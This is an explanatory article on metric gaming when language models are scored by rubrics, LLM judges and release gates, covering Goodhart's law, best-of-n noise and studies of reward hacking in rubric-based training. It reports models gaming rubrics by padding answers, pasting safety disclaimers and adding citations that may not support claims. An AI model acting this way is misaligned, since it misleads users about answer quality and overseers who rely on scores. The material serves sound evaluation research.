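# Metric gaming under evaluation rubrics: how models and teams learn the test instead of the task, and how to guard against it

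## What rubrics, judges and gates are

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to score language models on tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice or summarizing research. When something people care about depends on the score, a model or the team behind it may engage in metric gaming, which means raising the score in ways that don't improve performance on the underlying task, or that make it worse.

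Mathematics and programming tasks mostly don't need rubrics, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. No comparable check exists for a reply to someone who writes that their neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A good reply has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common. Developers can train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to overfit to surface features like length and formatting. A rubric instead breaks the overall judgment into small questions that anyone can read and dispute.

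The standard example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own list of criteria. *Dissecting HealthBench* counts 48,562 criteria in total, produced by 262 physicians across 60 countries. For the sore neck, *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints three of them: 9 points for instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, 6 points for advice to text less and call more, and a 5-point deduction for failing to advise seeking professional help if certain symptoms worsen. These lists can be very particular, and a sensible doctor might never mention calling instead of texting.

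Rubrics for research answers are longer. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses the DRACO rubrics, which have between 16 and 77 criteria per task. Just over half of the 3,934 criteria concern factual accuracy, while 855 concern breadth and depth, 556 presentation and 475 citations.

### From verdicts to a score

A judge, which may be a person or a language model, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. (Some papers call the judge a "verifier".) Aggregation is the rule that turns those verdicts into one score. The standard rule, which Gunjal and colleagues use in one version of their method, adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight:

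score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

w is the weight of a criterion, and v is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics. Some other rules behave quite differently.

Take a question that calls for a recommendation, a rubric of five criteria, and two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
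|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct recommendation | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names the alternatives | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cites sources | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| States a caveat | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has a clear structure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Both answers score 10 of 15 (67%), even though correctness has the largest weight in the rubric and anyone who had to act on the advice would want Answer A. Answer A recommends the right action but omits the alternatives and the caveat. Answer B recommends the wrong action but covers the alternatives, cites sources, includes a caveat and reads well.

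Real rubrics can have this property too. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions, gives core findings a weight of 3, supporting points 2 and nice-to-have details 1. According to *Autorubric* (2026), only 14% of the benchmark's 931 criteria are core findings, while 51% are supporting points and 35% are details. Across all the questions combined, core findings carry just under a quarter of the weight, so a system that missed every one of them and met all the other criteria would score about 77%.

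All five criteria in the table are presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something. An absence criterion rewards an answer for avoiding an error or fault. Gunjal and colleagues phrase absence criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and weight them at 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. HealthBench instead gives negative points for faults. Its criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the sum of the points that apply divided by the total positive points available.

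Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation. It forfeits 8 points because it gives no specific dose for the clotting factor, and 10 because it never says to call for help, an omission that also triggers a 10-point deduction. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −12%, which their scoring rule raises to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) instead averages scores over conversations and clips only the average, so a negative score on one answer lowers the overall result.

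The deductions in the haemophilia and sore neck cases penalise omissions, so a model avoids them by adding a sentence, even though they look like absence criteria. A negative weight therefore does not by itself reward restraint. A penalty for inventing something comes closer. The draft rubric for summaries of clinical evidence in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation, compared with the 5 points it awards for getting both the direction and the size of the effect right.

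### The language model as judge

Running one model through HealthBench once takes 48,562 verdicts, so language models usually do the judging. A program sends the judge the user's question, the answer and one criterion, and the judge returns a verdict. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses typical instructions, which tell the judge to output 1 if the answer fully meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, to go by meaning rather than matching keywords, and to add a brief justification.

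Another line in those instructions matters more for gaming: "Do not penalize for weaknesses outside the scope of this criterion." This is reasonable, since otherwise one bad paragraph would lower an answer's score on every line of the rubric. But it also means that an invented statistic doesn't lower the score unless some criterion covers it.

Judges also make mistakes, and a stronger judge can catch some of them. A reference judge is a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, that evaluators use only for checking, not for reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used one model to score answers during training and reserved a panel of three others (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to re-mark the same answers against the same rubrics.

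### Examination, reward and gate

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that the same weighted score can be used to evaluate a model, to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as a reward in training. To evaluate a finished model, developers run it through a fixed set of questions and average the scores, without changing the model.

In reinforcement learning, the score is used to change the model. In the standard example, Gunjal and colleagues had a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) write 16 answers to each question. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer using a rubric that another language model had written for that question, usually by consulting a reference answer. The training algorithm then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely, and the cycle repeated. With about 20,000 medical questions and an average of 7.5 criteria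 per question, one pass through the questions requires about 2.4 million judgments if the judge scores each criterion separately.

If answers A and B are in such a group and the average score is 8 of 15, both are two points above average. The update therefore pushes the model towards the well-presented wrong recommendation as strongly as towards the plainly presented right one.

Training on rubrics can still work. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. This beat training on ratings without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. The GPQA-Diamond result is probably the better evidence, because multiple-choice exams are marked without a rubric.

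A gate is a rule that ties a decision to a score or a threshold. This definition covers rewards in training, releases, rankings and purchases. If a team releases any system that scores at least 65%, it will release both a system that answers like A and one that answers like B.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing assistant. A new build goes forward only if it meets all five thresholds, including 80% task success, a 95% pass rate on safety tests and 80% "evidence coverage", the share of tests requiring retrieval in which the answer shows a source. If any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, the gate rejects the build outright. Builds that miss by less go to the engineers. Over 38 runs, the gate rejected two builds, both because of low evidence coverage. This crude measure was useful, but it doesn't test whether the sources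 support the answers.

One way to address the problem of answer B is to set a separate threshold for each quality. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for deploying language models in high-stakes fields, requires this because a system can fail on one quality and still pass if the only threshold is on the average. Someone still has to choose each threshold and justify it.

### Gaming, and what resembles it

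In each of these jobs the rubric score is a proxy score, meaning the number that people or algorithms optimise, rather than the quality it stands for. The problem with optimising proxies was known long before language models. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by policymakers (as restated in Goodhart, 2006). The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics in the 1970s. He argued that the more decisions depend on a number, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a Soviet factory with a production target in tonnes, which made its heaviest product, such as the largest nails.

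Under the milder form of Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, which is enough to cause trouble. The popular version is stronger, and comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong for most rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, made rubric scores the target, and their model still did better on a separate exam.

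Reward hacking is metric gaming that a model learns in training because the proxy score is its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it disables its vision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a familiar case in language models, where a model writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality.

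Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, this can hold only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant, meaning that it gives the same reward whatever the model does. A model can't learn anything from a constant reward, so every useful proxy is hackable in principle. The theorem does not show how likely a particular training run is to produce harmful behaviour.

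Gaming happens when training or tuning moves answers towards B because the features of B earn points, whether or not anyone intends it. A bad answer with a high score is not by itself evidence of gaming. Answer B may come from a model that does not know the right recommendation, and that lack of ability would exist even if nobody had ever scored its answers.

Leaked test questions also raise scores. Campbell describes a school experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. A language model whose training data included the test questions is in much the same position as those pupils.

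Testing on fresh questions and on a held-out measure, one that the optimising model or team neither trains on nor sees, distinguishes leaked questions, gaming and honest improvement reasonably well. A gain from leaked questions disappears on fresh ones. A gain from gaming persists on fresh questions scored with the same kind of rubric, because the same habits still earn points, but it does not appear on the held-out measure. Honest improvement appears on both. Real training runs tend to produce a mix of these gains. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with a strong judge, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

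Gaming tends to show up in the length, citations and form of answers. Verbose answers keep adding points because each one is another chance to meet a criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this as over-optimising for "completeness". Over-cited answers include references because a criterion rewards them, whether or not the cited works support the claims. Other answers copy the rubric's layout and vocabulary. Shan and Shao give the example of a model that writes "I have ensured safety" without having done any of the reasoning.

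## Why a gate puts pressure on the score

A fairly crude rubric can still be useful if nobody optimises against it. Once a reward, a release or a sale depends on the score, people and algorithms search for ways to raise it, and the rubric has to withstand that search. Evaluation designers should therefore estimate who or what will be searching, and how intensively, before they write any criteria.

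The search takes four common forms. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm updates the model after every batch of answers. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers to the same question from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. In prompt tuning, engineers reword the model's instructions and keep whichever version scores best. A team can also submit to the same test repeatedly and report its best result. A training run that collects millions of verdicts puts far more pressure on a rubric than an engineer who tries six prompts in an afternoon, and it can turn up habits that no engineer would have thought of trying.

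### Picking the best of a hundred

Best-of-n is the easiest case to work out. Suppose a model writes many answers to one question, and their true quality varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Assume that quality and error are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1. Their variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55 above the mean. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that, about 1.77. The winner is much better than a typical answer, but on average its lead in quality is only half its lead in score.

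| Answers to choose from | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When the averages are zero, as here, it is:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

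A noisier judge lowers that fraction, but it also spreads the scores out, which raises the winning score. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 5.6 but has a quality of only 1.1. Anyone comparing the two winning scores would conclude that the noisier judge had found the better answer.

When a team resubmits an unchanged system and reports its best score, the whole gain is error. With 20 submissions, the gain averages 1.87 standard deviations of the noise.

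In the table, quality lags behind the score but never falls, a result that depends on the errors being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur between the goal and the measure, which is the tail of the error distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. Long-tailed errors favour the strong version. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that the effect depends on how thick the error's tail is relative to the goal's.

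For example, suppose a judge scores every answer accurately, except that it adds ten points for a phrase that appears in one answer in a hundred. The answer it scores highest out of 30 then has an average quality of about 1.5. Out of 100, the average is only 1.1, because there is a 63% chance that at least one answer contains the phrase, and such an answer almost always wins whatever its quality. With far larger pools the average rises again, because the judge can choose between several answers with the phrase. This judge would look excellent in an ordinary accuracy check, because it scores 99% of answers correctly.

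### When points and quality compete

Quality can also fall without any large error when earning points takes effort or space away from something the score leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this happens with employees. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

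Both can be right, and the model shows what decides between them. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, the best bonus for the first is positive only when

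B₁ > B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort, so the condition compares the employer's gains and losses. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ and the right-hand side are negative, and a bonus for the measured task improves work on both tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a starker example from home improvement. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This assumes the contractor will take some care without a bonus, which is plausible for people who take pride in their work.

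Space in a language model's answer is similarly limited when the answer has a length cap or its reader will only read so much. If 60 words of standard caveats push out the explanation of why the recommendation suits this particular patient, and no criterion covers that explanation, the score rises even though the answer is worse. Other criteria are more like complements, because meeting them can improve the rest of the answer. When a model has to find a source for its recommendation, the search may reveal that the recommendation is wrong.

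*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how the gains and losses can follow one another. In its example, a recommendation system affects four things that its designers value equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward the system only for the first two.

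Suppose the two rewarded values start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. At first, shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total, because so little has gone into them. The total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. But the proxy score is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the algorithm keeps shifting resources until the rewarded values are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. The proxy score and the total are then both 14.1, which leaves the total lower than at the start.

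Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimisation settles down, every value missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. They also prove that the losses can be unlimited if the neglected values have enough room to fall and no single value can grow without limit while overall utility holds up. Rubric scores stop at 100%, so the result about unlimited losses doesn't carry over directly. But the order of events, with improvement first and losses later, does carry over, so an early check that finds real improvement is no evidence that later training will bring more.

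### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as one. The single criterion "The answer cites sources" can fail in all four ways.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection effect from the table. If a judge sometimes mistakes a bare web link for a source, that mistake will be more common among winning answers than among answers in general. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats it as probably the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the winner's score accordingly.

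*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes answers into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among ordinary answers with zero to five citations, more may well be better, but that is little evidence about an answer with forty. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example, and mention that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. This variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because nothing looks wrong until answers leave the usual range.

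In *causal* Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. People who have read the literature cite more of it and get more things right. Adding references to a finished answer raises its score but involves no reading. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who improves a class's results by altering the grades.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits their knowledge of the measure. A vendor who knows that the judge can't open links might supply convincing references to nonexistent papers. Incentives can create such a goal. In a possibly apocryphal story, the colonial government in India offered a reward for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding them. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger models.

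The variants need different remedies. Averaging several verdicts on each answer reduces the noise that causes the regressional variant, but it doesn't help with an answer that has forty citations, because every judge will mark that answer as meeting the criterion.

### What a pass mark adds

A threshold changes where on the scale a team feels pressure to raise its score. Suppose a team can release its system only if an evaluation answer scores at least 70, and passing is worth 15 units of effort to the team. Gaining a point takes 5 units of effort through substance, such as finding and checking a missing piece of evidence, but only 1 through show, such as adding a heading or a stock caveat.

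| Current score | Value of each missing point | Cost of passing through substance | Cost of passing through show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 100 | 20 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 50 | 10 |
| 68 | 7.50 | 10 | 2 |
| 72 | 0 | – | – |

At 50, both real work and cosmetic changes would take more than the 15 units a pass is worth, so the team gives up or starts again. At 60, only cosmetic changes are worth making. At 68, each missing point is worth 7.5 units, five times as much as at 60, so real work is worthwhile too, but adding two headings would still take 8 fewer units. At 72, the team has already passed and has no reason to improve anything.

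The case also suggests that a designer can help by limiting the points available for show. If only one such point is left, the team at 68 has to earn the other point it needs through substance. Together the two points take 6 units, which is still worthwhile for the team. A pass mark can therefore produce real effort from teams just below it, but only when no more points for show are available.

The team's third option is to resubmit the same answer until it passes by chance. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, an unchanged answer whose true score is 68 has a 16% chance of reaching 70 on any one attempt. The chance of reaching it at least once is about 50% in four attempts and 82% in ten.

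Schools provide some of the better evidence on how people respond to such lines. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms, one by the district in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002, tied accountability to the number of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the distribution, who were near the standard, but not among the weakest. This fits the table, since a pupil far below the standard is like the answer at 50, where even a large improvement would not have raised the school's count. It isn't necessarily gaming, because the pupils in the middle may have learned more.

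In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined the Regents Examinations, which New York high-school students have to pass to graduate. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, with important cut-offs at 55 and 65, and until 2012 teachers at the student's own school marked them. Honest marking should produce a fairly smooth distribution of scores, but they found too few scores just below the cut-offs and too many at or just above them. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a cut-off, or about 6% of all the tests taken.

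A rule that schools had to mark maths and science exams a second time if they scored between 60 and 64 made this easier. The rule would push scores up even with scrupulous markers, because a mistake against a student got a second look and a mistake in the student's favour usually didn't. An AI team that reruns its evaluation only when a system narrowly fails creates the same bias. When the state ended the re-marking in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking, although students still needed 65.

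Dee and colleagues found that pressure on schools, whether from accountability rules or performance pay, could not explain the teachers' manipulation of scores. They conclude that many teachers wanted to help students who were about to fail. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10, apparently because some students moved on without having learned the basics. Dee and colleagues also cite an Israeli programme of teacher bonuses that led to no increase in manipulation.

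A team whose system scores 68 is in much the same position as a school whose student scores 64, and can also be tempted to mark its own work generously. But training a model usually involves no pass mark, because the algorithm compares each answer with the average of its group, so a point is worth roughly as much at 40 as at 68. The model also needs no motive, since the algorithm reinforces whatever happened to score well.

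Thresholds reappear inside the rubric because most criteria are yes-or-no questions. An answer that almost meets a 7-point criterion can gain all seven points from one more sentence. Once the answer meets the criterion, covering the same subject in more depth earns nothing.

### Errors among the best answers

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how quality rises and then falls as a language model optimises a proxy. They used reward models, which predict human preferences, as proxies instead of rubrics. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement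 learning, and tracked the large reward model's scores for the results.

Its score (the "gold" score) rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple formulas describe the gold score's gain R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes the early gains, and β how quickly they fade. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

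The earlier example can't produce such a curve, because with independent, normally distributed errors, quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. The fall was smaller with larger proxy models. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

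These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were small by current standards and the gold score itself came from a model. They also don't show which errors in a proxy cause the damage. For rubrics, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of it.

Their argument starts from the standard result for this kind of training, in which the probability of each answer changes as follows:

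new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/λ)

The constant λ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Setting λ = 0.1 moves the model about as far as picking the best of nine answers would. If the original model's scores are spread evenly from 0 for its worst answer to 1 for its best, the top tenth of scores then receives 63% of the trained model's probability, and the bottom half receives less than 1%.

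Mistakes in ranking the worse answers therefore hardly matter. With a perfect score and λ = 0.1, the trained model's answers would beat the original model's 90% of the time. If the score ranked the worse half of answers in exactly the wrong order, the figure would still round to 90%. If it reversed the better half instead, the figure would drop to 60%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking only the top 10% correctly is enough to get close to the best possible result at moderate amounts of training. Their analysis assumes that two equally good answers always get the same score, so it doesn't cover cases where a padded answer outscores an equally good short one.

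Rubrics tend to be weak at separating strong answers, because two strong answers often meet all the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the questions alone, then checked how often the scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers, counting ties as wrong. Agreement was 66% for pairs from a weak model and 40% for pairs from a stronger one. To improve the rubrics, they repeatedly took the two highest-scoring answers from a pool, asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them, and turned the difference into a criterion. For a patient with serious symptoms, two excellent answers tied until the rubric required a statement that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. After four rounds, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to between 48% and 49%, so just over half of those pairs still ended in a tie or a disagreement.

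They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the rubrics. The first three columns below show how often it beat Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model, in comparisons judged by GPT-4.1.

| Training | General questions | Health | Finance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.17 |
| Imitating strong answers, no rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.30 |
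| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.30 |
| Refined rubrics | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.35 |

The win rates probably overstate how good the rubrics are, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same model for both roles so that differences in preference between writer and judge wouldn't confound the results. The HealthBench scores are more independent because physicians wrote the criteria, but they are still rubric scores.

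A gate can be better than no gate even when there is some gaming. Training on the initial rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 0.17 to 0.30, although the rubrics were crude and models trained on them for longer eventually got worse. In the first selection example, half of the winner's apparent advantage was noise, but the other half was real, and picking an answer at random would have lost it. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. The scores become less informative, but the overall outcome need not be worse than if the teacher had done nothing.

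The reply is correct but incomplete, because "no gate" is often the wrong comparison. On health questions, imitating strong answers did as well as the initial rubrics on HealthBench and better in the head-to-head comparisons, while in finance the rubrics did clearly better. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor also remains an exception. If an answer is worthless without some quality that the score leaves out, and pursuing points crowds that quality out, it's better not to reward the score at all. Light pressure is much easier to defend. Using a mediocre rubric to choose among ten answers will usually beat choosing at random, but using the same rubric as the reward for a long training run may do harm.

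## Writing the criteria

When a model's rubric scores rise but its answers don't improve, the rubric's owner has to work out why. The judge may be giving credit for things that aren't in the answers, or it may be applying the rubric correctly when the rubric rewards the wrong things. Clearer wording or a better judge reduces false credit, but neither fixes a rubric that awards points for coverage and almost none for accuracy.

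The owner can usually tell these causes apart with two comparisons. First, a reference judge re-marks answers from before and after training against the same rubric. If most of the gain disappears, the training judge was giving false credit. Second, judges who don't have the rubric compare the two sets. If they prefer the older answers even though the reference judge confirmed the gain, the criteria are probably at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons, and their results are a good guide to what needs fixing.

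### Credit for things that aren't there

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. They did each run twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields but cost substantially more.

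Every 25 training steps, the panel re-marked the model's answers to 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated an exploitation rate, which is the share of newly gained credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Here w is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. Suppose a model has gained credit since the previous check on criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

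| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Larger models didn't solve this. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. Results on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, were similar. The weak-judge model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the strong-judge model reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

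The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of gaming than its level. A judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will credit some of them by chance at each check, and those count as exploitation even if the model has learned nothing. The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored between 79 and 82 out of 100 on agreement with medical and science experts, and the strong training judge scored about 80. Requiring all three members to reject a credit makes the count more conservative, but some of the 15–28% under the strong judge may still be the panel's errors.

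Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 false credits, then sorted the explanations into three groups. One criterion from their rubrics can illustrate all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

| The judge's mistake | Share of false credits | An answer that might wrongly get credit |
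|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36% | Says plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but never mentions dilution |
| Treats an implied claim as stated | 35% | Says mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and leaves the judge to supply the mechanism |
| Accepts something merely similar | 29% | Says blood volume rises in pregnancy |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer of the same mistakes. A team that can afford one should probably start by using it, because even perfectly rewriting every compound criterion would address only about a third of the false credits.

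### A signal to stop training

Re-marking with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. A program then calculates how likely the same model would be to write each of those answers with the rubric in view, and how likely with only the question:

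gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

The difference is measured per token (a word or part of a word), so long answers don't dominate. It is normally negative, and moves towards zero as the answers the model writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric.

Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, then stalled or reversed. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never gave a reason to stop earlier. The gap takes little compute to calculate, but only teams with access to the model's probabilities can do so. It indicates when to stop training but doesn't identify what went wrong.

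In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 75% when it could see the medical rubrics. Without them, the weak-judge model scored no higher than 38% at any checkpoint in this comparison. The untrained model could already write most of what the rubrics required and mainly lacked information about which points the rubric writers had in mind. A good part of what rubric training teaches is probably what those writers tend to list.

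### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

For the second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that had trained under the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the original model. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

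| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

However, the judges without the rubric were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes. These sensible priorities amount to a second rubric, so the 78.4% shows that two reasonable standards conflict, not that patients would be worse off with the trained model. The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where these judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the pairs with a clear winner.

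Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the criteria explains this. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which is about what one would expect, since a model can paste a disclaimer into any answer.

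At those weights, errors lower the model's score very little. If it broke every absence criterion that it originally met, it would lose about 4.4 points out of 100 (51.6% of 8.6). Meeting an extra 5% of the presence criteria would make up for that loss.

The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but they also made more claims overall, and the share that were false hardly changed. The rating for factual correctness depended on the number of errors, so length alone may account for much of the fall in that rating.

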